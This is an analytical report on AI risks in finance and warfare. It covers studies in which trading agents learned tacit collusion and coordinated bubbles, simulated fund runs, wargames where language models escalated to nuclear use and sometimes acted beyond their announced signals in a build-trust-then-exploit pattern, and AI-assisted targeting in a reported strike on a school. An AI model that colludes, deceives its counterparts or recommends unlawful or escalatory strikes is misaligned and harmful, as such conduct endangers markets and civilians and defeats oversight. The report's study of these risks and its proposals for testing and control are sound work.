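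*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few speculators know what an asset is worth before anyone else does. Other traders, called noise traders, buy and sell at random. A market maker, the dealer who sets the price, sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders but not who placed them. Another group of investors ignores the news and buys when the price is low compared with the asset's long-term value. The speculators are Q-learning agents, like those in the pricing experiments, and each knows the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value.

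A simplified example shows what speculators gain by holding back. An asset trades at $100, two speculators know it is worth $110, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy.

| | Shares bought | Price paid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit | 3,333 each | $106.67 | $11,111 each |
| Both hold back | 2,500 each | $105.00 | $12,500 each |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 2,500 and 3,750 | $106.25 | $9,375 and $14,063 |

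Both earn more if they hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. Holding back also leaves the price $5 below the asset's value instead of $3.33, so everyone who relies on the price has poorer information.

In the simulations, the agents learned to hold back without communicating. When there was little noise, the price showed fairly clearly how heavily they had traded, and they held back through punishment. After a moderate price move they kept holding back, but after a large one they traded heavily, which reduced everyone's profits. Early in training, when the agents still acted mostly at random, heavy trading was most profitable, so they all adopted it and its profits shrank. By occasionally experimenting, they then learned that holding back was more profitable after moderate price moves. Holding back also kept price moves moderate, so the pattern sustained itself.

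When there was a lot of noise, the price revealed too little for punishment to work, but the agents still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. An agent that buys heavily while the random traders are also buying pays a high price and makes a large loss. It lowers its estimate of how profitable heavy buying is and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. If the random traders are selling, the agent makes a large profit and its estimate becomes too high, but it then keeps buying heavily and soon corrects the mistake. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence".

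*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the agents colluded when noise was low or high, but not in between. Collusion depended on punishment when noise was low and came from faulty learning when it was high. A supervisor who looks only for retaliation would therefore miss the collusion in noisy markets. Both kinds do similar damage by making prices less informative and the market less liquid, so a trade of a given size moves the price more. Reducing noise would weaken collusion from faulty learning but strengthen collusion that depends on punishment. Adding speculators weakens both.

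Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper denies any agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair objection to the word, especially for agents that merely learned badly. Dou and colleagues accept that what they call artificial stupidity may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense. The behavior still makes prices less accurate, whatever it is called.

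Goldstein argues that the results should carry over to real markets because AI agents, unlike people in a laboratory, don't know that they are in an experiment. That is true of agents that use a table of Q-values, but language models often recognise tests. The simulated market also had agents of the same design and conditions that never changed, whereas real trading firms use different designs and face changing conditions.

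*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a further study by the same team, which gave the agents a planning module so they could anticipate how a trade now would affect later opportunities. This market also contained trend-followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $110. The agents buy together until the price reaches $115, trend-followers join in, and the agents sell to them before the price drops back to $110.

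A shared plan among AI trading agents to create a price bubble should be hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each agent has a reason to abandon the plan, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing an agent that cheats. When trend-following was strong, the agents overcame both problems by combining several price triggers. This produced bubbles followed by sudden price falls, which endanger the market more than prices that respond too little to news.

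Each firm's records would show only an agent that bought on good news and sold at a profit. US law on market manipulation generally requires proof of intent, which is hard to find if no person planned the scheme. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers trades likely to send misleading signals, whatever the trader intended.

### Runs on sound funds

AI agents can also harm each other. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank (ECB) published without endorsing its views, studied withdrawals from a mutual fund. In their game, 30 AI investors each decide whether to withdraw their money, and 20 other investors always stay. Anyone who withdraws receives 1. Anyone who stays receives

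2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ measures how well the fund's investments are doing, and W is the number of investors who withdraw. The factor of 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them.

If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody else withdraws but only 0.79 when the other 29 AI investors do, so the right choice depends on what the others will do. If θ is 0.8, staying pays at least 1.05 whatever the others do, so nobody has a good reason to withdraw.

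A single AI investor, whether a Q-learning agent or a language model, made roughly the right choice, withdrawing when θ was below about 0.5. With 30 Q-learning agents, all withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. An investor who stayed received a larger payment with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average payoff was the same as before. With this change, the Q-learning agents caused a run on the fund even when staying was better whatever the others did.

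Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect". After bad outcomes from staying, the agents avoid it and never learn that it is usually safe. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody else withdraws. Staying then pays 2 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.6. At the learning rate in the experiment, each default lowers an agent's estimate by 10 percent, so five in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94. This is below the certain payment of 1 for withdrawing, so the agent starts to withdraw. It then learns about staying only from random experiments, which become rarer as training continues. Its withdrawals also reduce what the others earn by staying, which can lead them to leave too.

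The language model, DeepSeek's R1, calculated the average payoff, so the risk of default hardly changed its decisions. But when θ was in the middle range, some copies withdrew and others stayed, although all had identical instructions and a randomness setting of zero. At θ = 0.55, some copies predicted that the others would stay, while others planned for the worst case. Anand and colleagues took this from the model's chains of thought, so this part of the explanation depends on whether those texts accurately reflect how the model made its decisions. The copies' choices became more consistent when each received a slightly different private estimate of θ.

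A firm that tested either kind of agent alone would not have found these problems. To find them, it would need to run many copies together, ideally alongside other firms' agents.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Two older failures show how much damage even far simpler programs can do. On 6 May 2010, a US fund manager began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the manager set an algorithm to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell even faster.

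Within minutes, the Dow Jones share index was down nearly 1,000 points and some shares were trading for a cent. Most prices recovered within about 20 minutes. Economists still disagree about how much of this "flash crash" the fund's algorithm caused. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market.

In the summer of 2012, the US broker Knight Capital installed new order software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained old code, which the new orders activated on 1 August. This code could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept trading. The SEC found that Knight traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

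### What each control can catch

The technical standards under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, require firms to test a trading algorithm away from the live market and check that it won't contribute to disorderly trading, even under stress. Firms must also introduce the algorithm within preset limits and review any material change to it.

Knight would have prevented its accident by checking that all eight servers ran the same software. The algorithm in the flash crash did what its users had asked, so an ordinary test would have found nothing wrong. A simulation in which other programs responded to its sales might have revealed the feedback loop. An agent that keeps learning after its test gradually becomes different from the one tested, so a firm should freeze the policy it tested and treat each round of retraining as a material change.

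Limits on orders work even when nobody understands the strategy. The EU standards require firms to block orders whose price, value or volume is outside set bounds, and to cap the number of messages an algorithm sends. The US SEC's market-access rule requires brokers to block orders that appear erroneous or would exceed preset credit or capital limits.

That rule was already in force when Knight failed. A limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the program. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares ended up, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. Limits on the size of each order would not have helped much, because the program split its trading into a huge number of small orders. In the flash crash, a minimum price would have stopped the fund's sales as the market fell. But order limits would not detect the speculators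 in Dou and colleagues' simulations, which did harm by trading too little.

Live monitoring can catch problems that appear only in use. Under the EU standards, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor algorithmic trading, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Before the market opened on the morning of Knight's failure, its systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. When staff later tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

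Before launching an AI agent, a firm should define the agent's normal range of behaviour, such as its order sizes and share of trading volume. The firm can then set alerts for departures from that range. But a firm sees only its own orders, so an exchange or regulator has to watch for many agents selling at once.

The EU standards require a kill function, which cancels all of a firm's open orders at once. Knight lost about $10 million a minute until it stopped the program, so a kill function and someone with the authority to use it would have saved most of the money. Cancelling orders would not have undone the trades Knight had already made, which left it with positions worth more than $6 billion.

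Stopping can also do damage if many firms stop at once. During the flash crash, many automated traders paused because prices had moved beyond their own safety limits. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together the pauses left hardly any buyers for some shares. Firms and exchanges should rehearse what happens when several large traders stop at the same time.

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading for everyone. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second automatic pause in the futures market halted the fall there, and prices began to recover. The circuit breaker for the whole US stock market required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, so it was not triggered. Today, trading halts when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close, and separate price bands apply to individual shares. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6 percent at its lowest point in the crash, so the current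 rule would have halted trading, but only after most of the fall had happened. The rule would not have stopped Knight, which was buying some shares and selling others.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) suggests circuit breakers to limit excessive withdrawals. For a mutual fund, this would mean suspending withdrawals, because halting share trading would not stop investors from asking the fund for their money. A pause gives people time to check whether the fund is sound. But it would not retrain Q-learning agents that have learned to join a run on the fund, so they might withdraw again as soon as it reopened.

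Records let investigators reconstruct what happened. US regulators needed nearly five months to publish their full report on the flash crash, and the SEC later ordered the industry to build a database that tracks orders across markets. In the EU, high-frequency traders must keep time-stamped records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, for five years. Reports on completed trades must identify the algorithm that made the investment decision.

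Order records show what an agent did but not why. To replay a decision, a firm also has to save the exact version of the model, the data it received and any random numbers it used. For a language model, the firm should also keep the full prompt and the raw chain of thought.

### Gaps in the rules

EU and US trading rules apply to automated trading in general, so they cover AI agents. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading. Such briefings help national supervisors apply the rules consistently but do not impose new duties on firms.

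US banks also have guidance on model risk, under which people independent of a model's developers should validate it and monitor it in use. The banking agencies revised this guidance in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI outside its scope. A bank that lets a language model place trades by itself must still follow the market-access rule if it trades as a broker, but the guidance does not cover how to validate the model. The guidance also does not apply to hedge funds.

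The rules also expect each firm to test its own system, without its rivals' agents. A supervisor or an exchange could test the agents together by asking firms to submit them to a shared simulator that no firm could inspect. The simulator would have to include sudden changes in market conditions, or it would repeat a weakness of the existing experiments.

### The Bank of England and the traders

In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at an ECB conference in June, Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden argued that central banks must adapt quickly as AI changes finance. She said that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that a person probably could not approve everything an agent does (Seers, 2026). FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her as asking both whether firms use the models well and whether the financial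 system can "observe and contain" what the models do.

Breeden's main concern about trading was that agents might respond to the same event in the same way and worsen a crisis. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, the Bank of England is studying this herding with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements. It is also considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would restrict trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

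Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, added collusion to these concerns in November. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall also saw a threat to liquidity.

Traders consider autonomous agents a distant prospect. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders have an obvious interest in saying so, but they also know how their firms trade today. Breeden agrees that investors currently use AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. She disagrees with the traders about how soon that could change, and nobody has good data to settle the question.

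The available figures on AI trading are easy to misread. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey in which 52 percent of finance firms said they already used agentic AI, but this does not show how many let it trade. Anand and colleagues' article for the ECB repeats an estimate that machine-learning algorithms account for 60 to 70 percent of share trading in major markets. People have long given similar figures for all algorithmic trading, most of which follows fixed rules, so the estimate probably overstates the role of machine learning.

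Some firms use reinforcement learning for narrow tasks. Dou and colleagues mention an SEC-approved Nasdaq order type that relies on it, and report growing use of AI at leading hedge funds. But according to Goldstein, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. EU firms already have to identify the algorithm behind each trade, so supervisors could also ask them whether it learns, which model it runs on and whether a person approves its orders.

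## Testing AI advice in simulated crises

A trading firm can watch its agent at work and stop it when something goes wrong, but a defence ministry has no real nuclear crises in which to observe how a language model advises a government. Researchers therefore test models in wargames, simulated conflicts in which players make decisions under set rules.

### How a wargame test works

Researchers write a scenario, such as a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and a list of actions that runs from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Strategists call such a list an escalation ladder, a term that goes back to Herman Kahn, whose 1965 ladder had 44 rungs. Each turn, software sends the model a description of the situation, the past moves and the available actions. The model replies with a choice and its reasons. Once every player has chosen, the software works out the result and starts the next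 turn. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers run many games.

To score escalation, researchers give each rung of the escalation ladder a number. They can report the highest rung a model reached, the share of games in which it passed a threshold such as nuclear use, or its average action. The average can hide the most important decision. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) uses a ladder on which a full-scale conventional assault counts as 80, moving tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons forward as 175, and strategic nuclear war, which destroys cities, as 1,000. Nine turns of conventional assault and one of strategic nuclear war average 172, almost the same as ten turns of moving tactical nuclear weapons forward without firing any.

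Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes an early test in which all five models escalated in hard-to-predict ways, sometimes as far as nuclear use. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues tested both language models and national-security experts on a US–China crisis without nuclear options. Payne summarises the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. The study's own wording, quoted in Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), is more cautious: the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario. Those models are now several generations old, but newer tests have rarely included human experts.

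### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The escalation ladder had 30 rungs, which the models saw as descriptions without numbers.

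Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action, and then announced a public signal and chose a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. At nuclear levels, the software simulated accidents by replacing 5 to 15 percent of actions with higher ones. It disclosed each accident only to the side that had it.

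In the table, the nuclear figures cover 14 appearances per model, because a game against itself counts twice.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Action clearly exceeded the signal | 18% | 24% | 10% |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threats against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
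| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

In 95 percent of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. After an action at any nuclear level, including signalling alone, the rival de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gives 25 percent as the rate after nuclear use, but Payne reports that rate as 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another.

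Payne counted a signal as matched if the action was within 50 points of it. Comprehensive sanctions score 30 on his scale and a ground advance scores 70, so a model that announced sanctions and then sent in troops would count as consistent. Claude's signals matched 84 percent of its actions below 200 points, but 70 percent of its actions between 200 and 500 exceeded what it had announced. Payne reads this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Some of the contrast may come from the scale, which places all the conventional actions close together.

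GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17 percent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one. However, the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. The description of one included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action", and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A race for mineral rights is a better test of the deadline, because its description set a limit of 15 turns and never mentioned nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 played that scenario twice, and both times it reached the level of nuclear use and won. Two games are very few, but they suggest that a deadline can matter even when nothing in the scenario urges a nuclear attack.

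Gemini chose one of the three strategic nuclear wars, and the accident rule caused the other two. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, and the rule raised both to the top rung. Payne explains this in his text but includes both cases in his totals. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises him for counting them. The criticism is fair, since an overseer needs to know what the model recommended.

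### What the written reasoning added

The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, which corrects some false impressions their moves alone would give. In the game with the tactical strikes, a list of outcomes would show GPT-5.2 starting an all-out nuclear war, but in its reasoning GPT-5.2 described strikes "strictly limited to military targets". In the mineral race, it wrote on the last turn that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", which supports the idea that the deadline changed its behaviour.

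The text also shows how models misjudged each other. Just before GPT-5.2's tactical strikes, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it announced. An officer who relied on a model to read an enemy's intentions could use such a record to learn when the model's predictions tend to fail.

Payne argues that the models' reasoning probably influenced their moves, because they wrote their assessments first and were shown them again before choosing. But he also reports that, without a deadline, GPT-5.2 described its worsening position and still held back, which is evidence against this influence. Reasons written before a move may still not explain it faithfully. Payne could test whether the assessments affect the moves by editing them and checking whether the moves change, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents' plans.

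### Asking for nuclear advice 380,000 times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice instead of having them play. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, which supplies planning software to the US military. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping other states from building them. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

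On escalation, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The main measure, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use, ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both from Chinese developers. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

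The answers often changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Two staffs that ask a model the same question a minute apart may therefore get different advice. Five runs may also be too few. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, five runs will miss it 33 percent of the time.

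A model can give consistent advice and still recommend extreme action. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and chose inaction more often than any other model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Results in one area also did not carry over to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

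### Counting strikes on civilians

The laws of war clearly forbid some conventional attacks, whereas experts can disagree about a nuclear threat. Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack military targets but not civilian ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used this rule to test three older models. In each simulation, six copies of one model each led a fictional nation through a 14-turn air conflict. Every turn, each copy chose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which may be lawful to attack depending on the circumstances.

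| Average over 30 simulations per model | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a strike on civilians | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The models mostly avoided civilian targets. If all six copies had picked three actions at random every turn, they would have hit 42 per simulation. But simulations with any civilian strikes averaged about five, whichever model was playing. The models differed mainly in how often their simulations included any civilian strikes. After one copy hit a civilian target, others may have retaliated in kind, though Drinkall did not test this.

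Drinkall also estimated the civilian casualties of each strike from three past attacks on similar targets, which gave 5 for a bridge and 221 for a residential city. The average per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after a few turns would have missed most of this increase. However, the average doesn't account for how many strikes a model orders. If a model strikes only a hospital, its average is 210. If it also strikes twenty bridges, the average falls to about 15, even though the estimated total rises. Drinkall warns that the estimates are useful only for comparing models, and that the list of actions, half of which were strikes, may have encouraged aggression.

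### Whether the game or the model causes escalation

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, expected their AI players to escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a simulated border dispute in which the players led two nuclear powers, set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The analysts suspect that the goals of a game cause escalation, but they had only a few runs and can't tell whether the free choice of moves also mattered.

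Payne's rules give this suspicion some support. The side on the higher rung gained territory, and the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out nuclear war in the same turn. Claude justified one threat against cities partly by "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'". In reply to a related criticism, that the Cold War setting steered the models, Payne points out that they behaved very differently from one another in that setting and that their habits did not depend on which country they led. So the setting did not dictate the models' moves, but it could still have made all of them more aggressive.

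Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of their training text. Books on nuclear strategy contain a lot about threats and resolve and little about accepting defeat. They add that games between models provide data about the models, not about how people would act in a crisis. That is a good reason not to use such games to predict wars, but someone buying a model wants data about the model. League and Dawson propose to settle the dispute about causes by varying the goals and the format of the moves while keeping the model and scenario fixed, which they estimate would take a few hundred runs.

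Small changes to a question can also change the advice. Jensen and colleagues found that adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM. The country being advised mattered more. Averaged over all models, the share was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some states do plan to threaten nuclear use early. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

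A model may also recognise a familiar story or a test. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before, which suggests that the model was repeating history. A crisis between "State Alpha" and "State Beta" is easy to recognise as an exercise, and a model might then hold back, or escalate because nobody can get hurt. Payne, Drinkall, and Jensen and colleagues did not measure whether their models recognised the test, so the direction of any effect on their results is unknown.

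Nuclear questions also lack an agreed correct answer, so Jensen and colleagues measured only how the models' answers varied and what changed them. They collected no human answers for comparison. They said experts disagree so much that they would have needed a wide range of them, and they want future studies to collect those answers. A buyer could then see whether a model's advice fell outside the range of professional opinion, though this would not prove the model right or wrong.

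### Playing a leader and advising one

GPT-5.2, which took part in both nuclear studies, reached the level of nuclear use in 64 percent of its appearances in Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because a player gets many chances to escalate in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of games of that length. The rest could come from the rules, the goals, the rival's moves or the model's role as leader. To find out how much the role matters, researchers would have to give a model the same crisis twice, once as the leader and once as an adviser.

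Payne says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He expects them to influence people through work such as selecting targets and assessing the risk of escalation. A model advising on such work can do harm by leaving out a good option, and a game with a fixed list of actions cannot reveal that omission. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation. The original arms-control question allowed only full cooperation or none, so it may have made some models look less cooperative than they are.

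The effect of advice also depends on what people do with it. None of these studies tested whether officers made better or worse decisions after reading a model's recommendation.

### What to require from a test report

Drinkall argues that choosing a model for military use means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. A buyer who has to make that choice could reasonably ask the vendor for a report that contains:

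1. The exact system tested, including the model version, standing instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues warn that a configured system may behave differently from the model underneath, so the vendor should repeat the tests after every update.
2. All the prompts, rules and scores, with a clear statement of what the players had to achieve and whether the game rewarded escalation.
3. Many runs of each scenario and the rate at which they agreed. To support a claim that fewer than 1 percent of runs contain an unlawful strike, with 95 percent confidence, a vendor needs about 300 runs without one.
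4. Results with and without a deadline, an explicit goal and a threat to the state's survival, and in every language the staff will use.
5. Separate counts of threats, uses of force, accidents, refusals and failures to answer, instead of a single average.
6. Answers in the model's own words, or at least an option to reject the whole list.
7. Answers from experienced officers to the same scenarios, including how much they disagreed, and a lawyer's review of any strikes the model proposed.
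8. A comparison of officers' decisions with and without the model's advice.
9. The full logs, including the model's reasoning and any remarks that it might be taking a test.

The buyer should also write some scenarios of its own and keep them secret until the test. A vendor who knows the scenarios in advance can train a model to respond well to them without changing the advice it would give in a crisis that nobody foresaw.

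## Reviewing AI-generated military plans and targets

Military staffs already use AI outside simulations to draft courses of action for a mission and to propose individual targets. A reviewer of a plan has to check many assumptions at once. Targets are hard to review mainly because software can propose hundreds of them in a day.

### COA-GPT and planning by numbers

In 2024, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich at the U.S. Army's research laboratory introduced COA-GPT, an early attempt to draft plans with a language model. An officer describes the mission, the terrain and the forces on both sides. Within seconds, the model returns several courses of action, each with an order for every unit, such as moving to a bridge or attacking a particular enemy. The officer can ask in ordinary language for changes and then run the plan in a simulator.

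Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a version of the video game StarCraft II that they had adapted to resemble a land battle. The friendly force had to cross bridges and defeat the enemy on the far side. The researchers reported that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster than reinforcement-learning agents and adapted them more easily to a commander's wishes. But they tested only one scenario in a game, and the model it used is now several generations old.

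The test scored a plan by adding points for units that crossed and enemy units destroyed, and subtracting points for friendly losses. Suppose each unit counts for 10 points. A plan that gets eight units across, destroys ten enemy units and loses four friendly units scores 140. So does a more cautious plan that gets eight across, destroys six and loses none. A commander would care a great deal about the difference, and about things the score leaves out, such as a village next to the bridge.

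Gallitelli, an Italian army major, warns against relying too heavily on such numbers in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), which uses COA-GPT as its case study. He compares the danger to the body count in Vietnam, where U.S. commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and the count was a poor indicator of the enemy's will to fight. In a later study, only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

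The comparison applies more to the people who choose between COA-GPT's plans than to the model, which did not train on the score. Gallitelli also accepts that numbers have some use, citing an analysis of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991 that supports force ratios and casualty estimates as guides to the outcome. A reviewer can also use a score as a guide, but should write down what it leaves out before seeing which plan scored highest.

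### From sensor data to a strike

The U.S. military calls the process that leads to a strike the kill chain. The table follows a hypothetical target, a warehouse with trucks parked outside, through that process and shows where the reasons for striking it may be lost.

| Step | What happens | What the record contains | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Software combines drone video, satellite images and a database entry that lists the site as a depot | Links to the sources | The age of the images, and any conflict between sources |
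| Nomination | The software proposes the warehouse as a target | The label "supply depot" and a confidence figure | Other explanations, such as a food market |
| Ranking | The warehouse comes 40th out of 1,000 targets | A priority score | How much of the score reflects evidence |
| Weapon pairing | The software suggests a missile and estimates the harm to civilians | The weapon, the aim point and the estimate | The assumption about who is inside |
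| Legal review | A lawyer checks the strike, perhaps starting from an AI's draft | A written opinion | Doubts that the lawyer raised only in conversation |
| Decision | A commander approves or refuses | A name, a time and the decision | Why the commander agreed, and which alternatives they saw |

The ranking step shows how a number can hide a weak case. Suppose the software calculates

priority = 0.5 × military value + 0.3 × confidence + 0.2 × urgency.

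With a value of 0.8, a confidence of 0.9 and an urgency of 0.6, the warehouse scores 0.79. A suspected headquarters with a value of 1.0 and the same urgency gets the same score with a confidence of 0.57. A commander who sees 0.79 next to both targets can't tell that the second identification is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The confidence figure may also mislead, since a 90 percent chance that the software has found military trucks doesn't mean there is a 90 percent chance that the building is military.

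Having several reviewers helps only if they use different evidence. Suppose an analyst, an imagery specialist and a lawyer each catch half of all wrong targets. If their mistakes are independent, one wrong target in eight gets past all three. If all three trust the same database entry, they will tend to miss the same targets, and as many as half could get through. An entry that wrongly lists a building as a depot also lowers the estimate of civilian harm that the lawyer relies on.

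### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. U.S. forces relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the most detailed public account of Maven's role, reports that the system combines more than 150 data inputs and operates between the first intelligence reports and the later stages of review. Officials said that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that Cameron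 Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff had previously used eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven. Lyngaas cites several sources who said tools such as Claude searched the data and flagged potential targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a wider role for the combined system, which reportedly also ranked targets, recommended weapons and drafted legal justifications. If so, the same software took part in almost every step before the decision. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure is close to the number of targets struck, but they may not have been the same ones.

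Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command (Centcom), says people kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. None of these accounts give the number of recommendations officers rejected or the time they spent on each, which would show much more about human control than the number of targets struck.

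Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that people may have been unable to keep up with them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. His criticism is similar to Gallitelli's, since the number of targets struck doesn't show whether the war is going well. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking U.S. forces and oil tankers.

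### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Death tolls vary, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children died. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from a neighbouring military base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls.

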